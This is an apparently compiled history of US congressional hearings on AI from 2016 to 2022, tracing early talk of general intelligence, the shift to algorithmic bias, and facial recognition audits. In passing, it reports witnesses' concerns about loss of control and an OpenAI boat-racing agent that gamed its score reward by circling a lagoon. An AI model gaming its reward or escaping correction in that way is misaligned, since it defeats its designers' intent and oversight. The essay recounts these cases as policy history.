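# From algorithmic bias to frontier AI risk in congressional hearings, 2016 to 2025

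## How hearings set an agenda, and the two kinds of AI risk Congress has discussed

Between 2016 and 2025, committees of the United States Congress held many hearings on artificial intelligence (AI). The early ones dealt mostly with the technology's promise, with some speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. From 2019 to 2022, members concentrated on discrimination by automated systems and on facial recognition. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, attention moved towards the dangers of the most capable models, such as helping people build weapons. It is harder to establish whether the hearings on discrimination affected the later bills about dangerous models than to establish the order of events, and the answer depends partly on what a hearing can do.

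### What a hearing is and who controls it

A congressional hearing is a committee session in which invited witnesses give statements and answer members' questions, with a published record. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, divides hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather information on a subject that may become law. In oversight hearings, members review how the executive branch runs existing programmes. Investigative hearings look into suspected wrongdoing, and Senate committees hold confirmation hearings on the president's nominees. The types overlap in practice, and a committee can hold a legislative hearing to learn about a subject before anyone drafts a bill.

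The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, has wide freedom over how a hearing runs. Before a House hearing, staff usually write a memo on its scope and expected outcome, which the committee may publish as a hearing charter. Staff also look for witnesses and often interview them beforehand. The chair then sends each witness a formal invitation, which is required to testify. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a committee may invite only witnesses who hold one point of view. It may also include a celebrity to attract the press.

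Since the early 1970s, a House rule has entitled minority-party members to call their own witnesses on at least one day of any hearing. They rarely invoke it, because the threat is normally enough. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the rule as a backstop to negotiations in which the majority agrees to invite some of the minority's choices. Some committees give the minority a third of the witness places and others one place per panel, as the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) explained to their members. For one AI hearing in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024), the U.S. House of Representatives lists five witnesses, including an economist from a think tank, a Stanford law professor and an executive of a software trade association. Only Rumman Chowdhury, a responsible-AI researcher, is labeled "Minority Witness".

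Witnesses before most Senate committees submit written testimony at least a day ahead and then summarise it aloud. Members then ask questions, and in the House each member normally gets five minutes with each witness. Senate committees must make a transcript or recording of any public meeting available (Heitshusen, *Senate Committee Hearings*, 2017), while House committees generally print the transcript along with any supplementary material they approve. The written statements therefore often contain more than the exchanges that reach the news, and a proposal can be in the record even if no member asked about it.

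Most hearings lead to no law. A House committee that favours a bill typically asks the relevant agency for comment, holds a hearing, meets to amend the text (the "markup") and reports the result to the full chamber. It can stop at any of these points. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a 2006 guide, notes that committees act on only a minority of the bills that reach them, and no rule requires a committee to draft legislation from what it has heard. A hearing does reliably show that a chair thought the subject worth the committee's time. It also creates a public record of arguments and proposals that others may use later.

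### Whom committees choose to hear

Because the chair controls the witness list, testimony is better evidence of whom committees wanted to hear than of what experts in general believed at the time. The largest study of that choice is *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), by the political scientists Ban, Park and You. They collected 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the 755,540 witnesses by employer into 18 types. Federal officials ("bureaucrats" in the study) made up 25% of the witnesses whose affiliation was known. Corporations supplied 8.9%, think tanks and universities 8.5%, and labour unions 2.3%.

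The researchers then asked which witnesses provide what they call analytical information, meaning falsifiable statements about a policy, as opposed to anecdote or personal experience. They measured the share of certain keywords in each witness's testimony, using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and citizens without an organisation and religious groups scored lowest. The gap is modest, with an official using about 32 more such words than an ordinary citizen in testimony that averaged 1,923 words. The keyword share reflects how witnesses speak and doesn't measure the quality of their analysis.

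The findings on when committees call which witnesses, all from legislative hearings in the House, are more useful for the history of AI hearings. When there is no bill, committees call relatively more officials, researchers and corporations. Once there is a bill, they invite more people and a wider mix, with larger shares from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues explain the difference by the chair's purpose. A committee with no position to defend can use a hearing to learn, while one promoting a bill wants to know who will support it. An exploratory hearing on AI should therefore draw professors and company executives even if nobody has set out to favour them, so their presence alone does not prove that industry captured the committee.

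When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, officials' share of witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by two points, an increase of about a fifth. The drop in officials occurs mostly on subjects the president has made a priority. Control was divided this way in 2019 to 2020 and 2023 to 2024, so this pattern suggests House committees had a reason in both periods to look outside the executive branch for advice on AI. But these changes are averages over decades and are too small to predict who will testify at any single hearing.

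The study's third finding is that committees heard from proportionally fewer researchers after losing in-house advice on technology. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency that had advised committees on emerging technologies since the 1970s. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most, Energy and Commerce and Science, with the rest, before and after the abolition. The two committees' share of research witnesses dropped by at least 24%. Congress also cut committee staff that year, and with fewer people to find and prepare technical witnesses, the committees probably could not make up for the lost expertise. The estimate rests on only two committees, but one of them, House Science, later held several of the hearings on AI.

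The data end in 2018, just before the hearings on discrimination began in earnest. *Hearings on the Hill*, a 2024 book by the same authors, adds that witnesses give less analytical testimony as a committee grows more polarised. It also gives an example involving AI. In September 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, told witnesses that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, and the proposals were Blumenthal's framework for an AI law. Few statements link testimony to a proposal so directly, but Blumenthal was thanking the panel when he made it, and the committee had chosen the witnesses.

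### Bias and frontier risk

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system gives systematically worse or unfair results to some groups of people. The bias agenda is the wider set of concerns about discrimination, surveillance and accountability in automated decisions that were most prominent in congressional AI hearings from 2019 to 2022. In June 2019, the House Science Committee heard typical examples of systems that discriminated by gender when showing job advertisements, by race when predicting crime, and by income when choosing which neighbourhoods would see a commercial offer. These harms are already happening to identifiable people, and the usual explanation is skewed training data or careless design.

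Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risk means the large-scale harm they might do by helping someone carry out an attack or by escaping human control. Members of Congress have found biological weapons the easiest example to discuss. Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced two bills on the subject, one of which would have the health secretary prepare a strategy against the misuse of AI, especially for biological or chemical weapons. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Budd's office, refers to "potential catastrophic threats". Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is harder to picture, and senators have tended to discuss it in terms of AGI. A bipartisan working group in 2024, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global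 governance* (2024), wanted an analysis of how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and a policy framework based on the answer.

Some people, including Markey, hold both concerns. In December 2025 he reintroduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would ban algorithms that discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, require independent audits, and let people appeal an AI's decision to a human, according to GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025). The sponsors named in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) are all Democrats, whereas he had a Republican partner on weapons.

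The two concerns are further apart among researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety (roughly, frontier risk) or AI ethics (roughly, bias). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade 3,555 papers on how they dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4% as "disengagement", the lowest score, which went to any paper that never mentioned the other field. That would include a study of skin-cancer software that does not discuss weapons. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to join the two sets of problems, and only 32 attacked the other side. The results are much stronger evidence of separation than of hostility. A committee chair who invites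 experts from one field will therefore not necessarily hear about the other.

### Limited attention and solutions in waiting

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some problems get officials' attention and others wait. Attention is scarce because members have little time and committees have fewer opportunities to hear witnesses than they once did. By Ban and colleagues' count, about one-fifth as many witnesses testify now as at the peak in the late 1970s.

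The multiple streams framework is an influential account from the 1980s, which *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies to American AI policy. The framework separates three processes that develop largely independently. People come to see certain conditions as problems, often because of a striking event or statistic. Specialists work on solutions, dropping those that seem impractical or conflict with prevailing values. The political climate changes with public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups. A subject gets onto the agenda when somebody joins all three during a favourable moment, called a policy window. A solution may therefore be older than the problem it ends up attached to. For example, audits designed to detect discrimination in hiring tools could already be available when legislators start to worry about AI models that give dangerous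 help with virology.

Officials also usually add new aims to an existing programme rather than replace the old ones outright, a process called layering. Schiff found that federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 treated ethics as an addition to a strategy built around economic growth and competition. Frontier risk could likewise have been added to the bias agenda, with the same bills and agencies covering both. But it could equally have been added to national security policy, which had its own committees and experts.

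### Four ways the agendas could be related

Congress held hearings on algorithmic bias before it held hearings on frontier risk, but the order alone doesn't show whether the earlier hearings helped bring about the later ones, delayed them, or had no effect. A similar problem arises with the common criticism that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests this claim by asking whether each supposed effect happened and whether the talk caused it. For instance, technology executives do speak up in AI policy debates, and some argue for self-regulation, but companies in other profitable markets do the same without any talk of extinction. These two questions also apply to each of the relations below.

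The bias hearings may have enabled later work on frontier AI risk by teaching members and staff how to think about AI and giving them tools they could reuse. If so, witnesses on discrimination should have returned to testify about powerful models. Requirements for algorithmic impact assessments, which document a system's likely effects on people, should also have reappeared as requirements for frontier risk evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Both kinds of bill might assign work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes measurement methods and voluntary standards. Copied wording, or a sponsor who credits the earlier work, would be strong evidence of this influence. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because two AI bills could both have borrowed from environmental law, which has long required written assessments before a project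 goes ahead.

**Crowding out** means that one issue's gain in attention causes another's loss, and the loss has to be visible. If bias crowded out advanced AI, talk of advanced AI would shrink in the committees that took up bias, and hearings with room for both subjects would give that room to bias. After 2022 the effect could run the other way, with frontier risk pushing out bias. A falling share of hearings isn't enough to show a loss, because if the total number of AI hearings doubles, bias can fall from half of them to a third and still get more hearings than before. And the total was growing. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with or mentioned AI in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), and mentions of AI across bills and official reports had more than tripled since the previous Congress. A growing total makes crowding out less likely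 but doesn't rule it out, because a chair's calendar may be full even when Congress as a whole is doing more.

Disputes over bias could damage frontier-risk bills by association. If one party comes to see rules against bias as the other's political project, its members might also oppose frontier-risk bills that use the same vocabulary or rely on the same agency, even if they fear AI-made weapons. Evidence of this could include opponents objecting to safety testing on the ground that it would let regulators control a model's opinions, sponsors avoiding words such as "fairness", and bills with bias provisions drawing fewer Republican co-sponsors than otherwise similar bills without them. Opposition alone would be weak evidence, since a member who dislikes regulation would vote against both kinds of bill.

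The **independence** explanation is that an outside event, most likely the release of ChatGPT, drew Congress's attention to frontier risk. If so, interest should have jumped within months of the release, including in committees that had paid little attention to bias, and members should have given the chatbot as their reason. There are signs of this. Frank Lucas, the Republican chair, brought up ChatGPT in his opening statement at the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* hearing in the 118th Congress. But a jump would explain only when the hearings took place. Under the multiple streams framework, a sudden event can supply the problem while older work supplies the solution, so independence could be right about the timing and the enabling explanation right about the contents of the bills. Comparing committees would be the best test. If those with no history of bias hearings took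 up frontier risk as quickly as those with a long one, and arrived at much the same proposals, the earlier hearings probably mattered little.

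## The first AI hearings, 2016 to 2018, and their talk of general intelligence

Congress heard about general intelligence before bias became its main AI subject. On 30 November 2016, exactly six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified there and again in June 2018, at a House hearing that staff had organised around the difference between narrow and general AI. How members treated general intelligence in those two years is the baseline for judging whether bias later displaced it.

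### The Senate's first look

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) described the hearing as a broad overview of the technology, its policy implications and its effects on commerce. The White House had published a report with 23 recommendations on AI the month before. Cruz thought this was the first congressional hearing on AI, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

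*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, lists five invited witnesses: Brockman; Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory; and Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at a Texas cancer centre. Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, counted four on the panel. Nobody on the list came from a union or a civil rights group, which fits the pattern Ban and colleagues found for hearings with no bill attached.

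In his written testimony, Brockman asked the government to maintain or increase its funding of basic AI research, which was about $1.1 billion in 2015 for unclassified work. He also wanted it to measure progress publicly, partly through contests such as the self-driving competitions run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 the best car covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and in 2007 six of eleven teams finished an urban one. Finally, he wanted industry and government to coordinate on safety, security and ethics, because the internet's builders had treated security as an afterthought and companies were still dealing with the consequences.

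Brockman told the senators that the field was moving from narrow systems to general ones. He used "general" to mean systems that combine several abilities and can improvise when they run into trouble, which is a much lower bar than matching people. He wrote that such systems would need new tests so that the government could follow their progress and respond. Later proposals for frontier risk evaluations rest on the same reasoning, but Brockman proposed measuring how capable the systems were and didn't mention testing them for dangerous abilities.

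Moore (2016) focused mainly on talent. He estimated that a computer science graduate with expert AI training adds between $5 million and $10 million to a company's bottom line, and he feared that the resulting salaries would empty the universities that train these experts. He suggested "star grants" lasting several years for the top 100 researchers. He also called for a science of safety and trust, since traditional methods of verifying software don't fully apply to a system that keeps learning. Like Brockman, he expected deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, to open a way from narrow to general AI. On regulation, he worried mostly that a delay in writing new rules would lead American inventions to take root abroad.

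*Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) gave the fullest treatment of risk. Horvitz described systems that take damaging actions nobody intended, attackers who corrupt a system's parts, and fears that smart systems might alter their own operating parameters, which is close to what later hearings would call loss of control. He proposed ordinary engineering remedies, namely mathematical proof that a program stays within set limits, monitoring while it runs, and failsafe design. He also warned that software advising judges on bail might "encode and amplify potential systematic biases" in its data. One witness at the first hearing therefore raised both of the later agendas, and he treated both as subjects for research. He came closest to proposing regulation when he suggested that formal industry standards on ethics might make sense in time, provided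 they did not impede innovation.

Press reports suggest that the senators were more excited than alarmed. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) reported that Cruz said AI could raise American labour productivity by 40%, and that Gary Peters, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, brought up the 35,000 people who die on the roads each year, 94% through human error. Cruz also wanted the country to keep its lead as China and others invested, according to Route Fifty. CRA noticed that members seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. The witnesses discussed jobs at length in their written statements. Horvitz called the need to retrain workers urgent, and Moore passed on economists' warnings about middle-income occupations.

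The Register (2016) reported that the committee raised the long-term danger of AI by citing Elon Musk, then a co-chair of OpenAI, who had compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Brockman replied that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to work on questions people could already answer. Moore compared the systems of the day to "idiot savants". Neither reply gave senators a reason to act on the long-term danger, even though Brockman's came from OpenAI, the laboratory most committed to building general AI.

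### Automated decisions and government adoption

The next two inquiries were about AI in use. In December 2017 another Senate Commerce subcommittee examined machine learning. The Senate Commerce Committee published the record as *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), a title that anticipates the focus on automated decisions in the bias hearings from 2019. That same December, members introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an advisory committee in the Commerce Department. The bill defined artificial general intelligence as a notional future system but gave no agency any power over such a system.

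In February 2018 Will Hurd, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee's information technology subcommittee, announced three hearings on AI over three months. According to the committee's *Game Changers* (2018), they were meant to develop criteria for how the government should understand and adopt AI. Hurd said he also wanted to keep the United States in the lead. The chipmakers Intel and NVIDIA appeared at the first hearing, according to insideHPC's *Intel and NVIDIA at Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The last hearing covered public policy, and the subcommittee's leaders then published a white paper on jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. Bias was therefore already one of several AI policy topics in the House in 2018.

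### The House hearing on AGI, June 2018

Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee, on research and on energy, held a joint hearing on 26 June 2018. Staff wrote in the hearing charter that the purpose was to understand "the difference between narrow and general intelligence" and to examine current AGI research and its implications. Three witnesses attended: Brockman; Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had created ImageNet, the image collection that helped start the deep learning boom. Li, who was also a chief scientist at Google Cloud, appeared for AI4ALL, a charity that introduces high school students from underrepresented groups to AI research. A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell, who directed a language technology institute at Carnegie Mellon, missed the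 hearing because of a medical emergency and sent written testimony.

Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, opened the hearing and said that AGI was decades away. She went on to quote Musk's view that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea and asked whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation". The idea sounded farfetched, she said, but scientists were discussing it. She said her constituents had more immediate worries about cybersecurity, privacy, the economy and jobs. She then mentioned two of her bills, one to prepare workers for AI and another to renew NIST's legal authority and direct it to support AI development.

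Brockman disagreed about the decades in his testimony to the House Science Committee. He said AI systems depend on algorithms, data and computing power. Data was becoming less of a limit, because new systems could learn from ordinary books or from simulations. OpenAI had found that the computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Had it doubled every 18 months, the customary pace for computer hardware, the increase would have been twelvefold. He expected the trend to last at least five more years on proven hardware. Nobody knew whether that would be enough to produce AGI, he argued, so nobody could safely rule it out. He asked the House to treat an early arrival as a real possibility, having given the Senate a range of ten to a hundred years eighteen months earlier.

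The weak point is the step from computing power to general ability, which he left open. Persons pressed on this, saying that human intelligence is hard to imitate partly because nobody has properly defined it. But Persons's own estimate had a thin basis too. GAO's work drew on a meeting of 21 experts in July 2017, and in his written statement he attributed the "decades" forecast to "some observers". He was firmer when he spoke, telling members that general AI was unlikely for decades "if at all".

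Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had used neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s, agreed with Brockman on the trend. He said that the algorithms had changed little since then but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking", so a huge leap was coming even without new ideas. He also complained that the opinions of GAO's experts, who had met a year earlier, were already somewhat dated, and he argued for bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment.

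The witnesses and members also used different definitions of general intelligence. Brockman defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Comstock meant intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks, and Persons meant something that equals or surpasses people in every context where they interact. A system could meet Comstock's definition years before it met the other two, so some of the disagreement over dates may have come from the different definitions.

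Brockman named three possible dangers: machines that pursue goals their operators have specified badly, malicious people who subvert deployed systems, and an economy that grows for its own sake without improving lives. In his written statement, he added a military arms race, which would push countries to deploy an AGI "without adequately verifying that it is safe". He noted that OpenAI's charter committed the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. He recommended that Congress invest in measuring how fast AI was progressing and what might slow it, and that it lay foundations for international coordination. He said the first would help the second, because if each government set up a measurement team, the teams would have a practical reason to talk to one another and agree on common standards.

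Brockman gave his best illustration of a badly specified goal in writing, after the hearing. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had asked whether an algorithm would ever override its data. Brockman described a system that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that the way to score was to win the race. The system instead found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, knocking over targets as they reappeared, while catching fire and ramming other boats. It had not ignored any data, but its designers had rewarded the score when they wanted it to follow the spirit of the race, which is much harder to write down as a formula. Comstock, also in writing, asked whether attackers using AGI could do more damage than the big data breaches of recent years. Brockman answered that advanced AI might increase the risk of attacks, make attackers harder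 to identify and lower the barriers to trying. Both ideas, the misdirected goal and the easier attack, appeared in a House committee's printed record in 2018 and are central to later debates on frontier risk.

Of the twelve members who asked questions, few pursued any of this. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked why Brockman and GAO disagreed about timing, then moved on to jobs. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how seriously to take the "doomsday" comparisons. Brockman compared AGI to the internet as it might have looked in the late 1950s, but with seventy years of consequences arriving in far less time. Comstock's first question was about education. Nobody asked about the arms race. Randy Weber, the Texas Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in "a really bad spot". All three witnesses said yes, including the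 one whose written statement warned that a more adversarial climate made a good outcome less likely. The committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, had already cited competing investments of, by some accounts, $7 billion from China by 2030, and a planned $24 billion from public and private sources in Europe.

### Bias on the same panel

Li raised different concerns with the subcommittees. In her written testimony, she cited a study showing that widely used facial recognition software was considerably more accurate on white men than on women or people with darker skin. She wanted the results of systems used in parole hearings and loan applications to be explainable. When Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, raised the lack of diversity among people building AI, Li took up the word "doomsday" and said hers would be waking up in twenty years to find the field's leaders no more diverse.

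Others besides her raised bias. Lipinski had said in his opening statement that biased data would produce biased results "from seemingly objective machines". Eddie Bernice Johnson, the full committee's senior Democrat, asked in hers for policies to prevent algorithmic bias. GAO reported an expert's concern that risk scores in criminal cases might violate defendants' right to equal protection if the scores took race, class or gender into account. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, sent every witness the same written questions about biased data. Most of the members who raised the issue were Democrats, but the record shows no Republican objecting.

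Li and Brockman disagreed over how much emphasis to give AGI. Asked in writing how best to advance it, Li cautioned against making it the focus at all. She wrote that researchers did not agree that distinguishing AI from AGI was necessary, or even that it made sense, and that ordinary AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and healthcare. Brockman argued the opposite in his testimony. Fairness, privacy and bias need serious attention, he wrote, but they concern existing systems and are the problems companies have most incentive to fix, whereas the challenges of AGI are neglected and may arrive sooner than people think. This is a reasonable argument for how one laboratory should divide its effort, but it is a weaker guide for Congress because it is doubtful that companies have that incentive. The customer for a parole algorithm, for example, is the state, and a prisoner whom the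 algorithm misjudges cannot switch to a competitor.

Brockman and Carbonell disagreed about AGI, but both addressed bias. In his written answers, Brockman classed bias in hiring and parole software as an unintended safety risk, alongside the problems OpenAI studied in more advanced systems. Carbonell, whose testimony treated AGI as a distant aspiration that researchers would approach in small steps, also answered Rosen at length on biased data. Their shared attention to bias matters more than their disagreement for the question of whether one subject crowded out the other. Staff had designed the hearing around AGI, but there was still plenty of time for bias, and no member suggested that one subject was taking time from the other.

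### Why no bill on AGI followed

These hearings led to no law or serious legislative effort to control AGI. The reason isn't stated in the record, but the most likely one is that AGI seemed far off. Comstock and Persons both spoke of it as decades away, and House members, who face voters every two years, may have had little incentive to act on something so distant.

Distance in time can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same committee was about to legislate on quantum computing, whose main benefits also lay in the future. Smith announced at the hearing that members would mark up the National Quantum Initiative Act, a bipartisan bill to speed up quantum research, the next day. Quantum computing promised economic growth, there was a foreign rival to compete with, and Congress could support it through a federal research programme, a familiar tool. Supporters of a bill on AGI would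 have had to explain what it was supposed to do. Congress finds it easier to fund a distant benefit than to regulate to prevent a distant harm, particularly when the rules would restrict an industry that members want to succeed against foreign rivals.

The witnesses gave little guidance on which policy instrument Congress should use. Carbonell wanted more money for research agencies, scholarships and perhaps a national AI centre. Li wanted public research, education and a more diverse workforce. When Esty asked about centres modelled on those for bioethics, Li was open to centres, boards or government committees but did not choose among them. Brockman had the most specific fear, but his remedy, measurement, was modest. It needed some money and staff but no new law on AGI, and it would have placed no duty on OpenAI or any other developer. That does not make the proposal insincere, because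 in 2018 there was no agreed test for a dangerous model, and a government will struggle to regulate a system if it cannot tell how capable the system is.

No agency was responsible for tracking the risks of AGI because there was no way to measure them. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked the panel whether the government needed a new agency. Brockman said no. He thought existing agencies were well placed and was encouraged by plans to give NIST a role. On jobs, Persons could name the Bureau of Labor Statistics and recommend that it collect better data on automation. For AGI, the nearest equivalent was the NIST bill, which Comstock and Smith described as supporting the development of AI and data science, with no mention of testing for danger. NIST would later do measurement work on both algorithmic bias and frontier AI risk, but in 2018 nobody had assigned it to watch for loss of control.

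Personnel changes may also have mattered. Democrats won the House that November, Comstock lost her seat, and Smith had already chosen to retire. So the Republicans who had called a hearing on general intelligence no longer controlled the schedule when the House Science Committee took up discriminatory algorithms in June 2019.

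## The hearings on bias and facial recognition, 2019 to 2022

Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, and several of the new committee chairs turned to the effects automated systems were already having on people. On 26 June 2019, exactly a year after its hearing on AGI, the House Science Committee met to discuss the social and ethical effects of AI. Eddie Bernice Johnson, now the chair, said that AI, or at least the kind built to do a single job, had moved from films into everyday use. She complained that the Trump administration treated ethics as an add-on to AI research, and Schiff later found much the same in federal documents from those years. By then the House Oversight Committee had held two hearings on facial recognition, and it held a third in January 2020.

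The new majority is only part of the explanation, because the Oversight Committee had already held a hearing on police use of facial recognition in March 2017, under Republican control. Staff summarized its findings in their memo for the first 2019 hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Hearing on "Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)"* (2019). Eighteen states had agreed to share their databases with the FBI, so that more than half of American adults were in facial recognition databases. GAO had recommended changes to the FBI's system in 2016, and in April 2019 it listed six priority recommendations that the bureau had not fully carried out.

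The change was sharper on the Science Committee, but Republicans there did not resist it. In a written statement, Frank Lucas, the senior Republican, recalled that the committee had examined AGI in the previous Congress. He then discussed spam filters, credit card fraud and technical standards.

### The audits of face analysis software

Much of the evidence on bias came from Joy Buolamwini, a graduate researcher at MIT and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who testified to both committees within five weeks. As a master's student, she had added ready-made face-tracking software to a coding project. It worked on her lighter-skinned colleagues but did not consistently detect her face until she put on a white mask.

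Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, traced the failure partly to the photographs researchers use to test such software. In 2014 Facebook researchers had reported 97.35% accuracy on a standard test set that was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Such averages can hide serious failures. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, a program that fails on 31% of them and on nobody else will still score above 98%.

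Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, therefore built a more balanced test set. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. They then tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female, and counted the errors separately for each combination of sex and skin type. Buolamwini took the idea of combining the two from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed in 1989 that courts rejected Black women's discrimination claims unless the women could prove discrimination against all women or all Black people.

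The results, published in 2018, showed error rates of no more than 1% for lighter-skinned men and, in the worst case, over 30% for darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin, the rate reached 47%. The program had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been almost as accurate for this group.

In 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate, published a second audit using the same method. The companies from the first audit had improved, but their software still did worst on darker-skinned women. Amazon's Rekognition, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 0% for lighter-skinned men and 31% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini gave these figures to the Science Committee, where she described the two groups as white men and women of colour.

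The audits also bear on Brockman's 2018 argument that companies have the most incentive to fix bias in existing systems. The head of quality assurance at one company told Buolamwini that the company hadn't tested its software on darker-skinned faces because it could sell the product without that extra effort. Yet IBM and Microsoft improved their software after she published her results. The incentive existed, but it seems to have depended on an outsider testing the software and newspapers reporting the results.

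Amazon contested the findings. According to Buolamwini, its general manager of AI, Matthew Wood, and its vice president for global public policy, Michael Punke, tried to discredit the research with false claims, including that she had not made her method available. She replied that it had been public since her 2017 thesis, and that IBM and Microsoft had used her paper to produce comparable data and results. More than 70 researchers signed an open letter defending the work and asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to the police. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later became a leading voice on loss of control of AI.

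Wood also made a better objection in his public response. He said that guessing a person's gender, which engineers call facial analysis, is a different task from facial recognition, which matches a face to a known individual. He added that the researchers had tested an outdated version of the product. The distinction between the two tasks is fair, because a program could misjudge someone's gender and still match the face correctly, and members of Congress often quoted the 31% as if it were the rate at which police would arrest the wrong person. But it doesn't excuse the errors of the gender software, which Amazon was also selling. In December 2019, NIST reported that many commercial matching algorithms also misidentified racial minorities, women, children and the elderly at substantially higher rates, although Amazon had not submitted its own for testing.

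### Three hearings on facial recognition

The Oversight Committee's staff approached the first hearing, on 22 May 2019, mainly as a matter of surveillance. Their memo focused on Supreme Court decisions about tracking and anonymity. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court had held that police conduct a search when they obtain records of where someone's mobile phone has been. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), it had stopped a state from demanding a civil rights group's membership list, and staff reasoned that a camera able to name everyone in a crowd would in effect compile such a list. The memo does not analyse equal protection, and it mentions racial and gender bias only in its summary of the 2017 hearing.

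The chair, Elijah Cummings of Maryland, had personal reasons for concern. He had walked with protesters in Baltimore in 2015 after Freddie Gray died at the hands of the police, and later learned that police had used facial recognition to find and arrest people in the crowds. He said at the hearing that they had probably scanned him too (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019, transcript).

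The five witnesses were Buolamwini; Andrew Ferguson, a law professor; Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's privacy centre; Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); and Cedric Alexander, a 40-year police veteran who had led an organisation of Black law enforcement executives. None represented a company or a federal agency. This fits Ban and colleagues' finding that House committees look outside the executive branch when the president belongs to the other party. However, only federal officials testified at the next hearing on the subject.

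Guliani described an ACLU test that had already caught the attention of several members. For about $12, the ACLU had used Amazon's software to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and found 28 false matches, three of them members of the committee. About 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up roughly a fifth of Congress. Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, later pointed out that the ACLU had accepted any match the software rated at least 80% likely, a threshold low enough to produce many false positives. But no federal rule required the police to use a stricter setting, so the ACLU's choice was not unrealistic.

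Buolamwini also cited police trials in Britain in which more than 90% of matches were false. The system was nearly always wrong when it flagged someone as wanted, but it did not misidentify 90% of the people who walked past. In a crowd with very few wanted people, even a fairly accurate system will produce mostly false alarms, and each one can still lead an officer to stop the wrong person.

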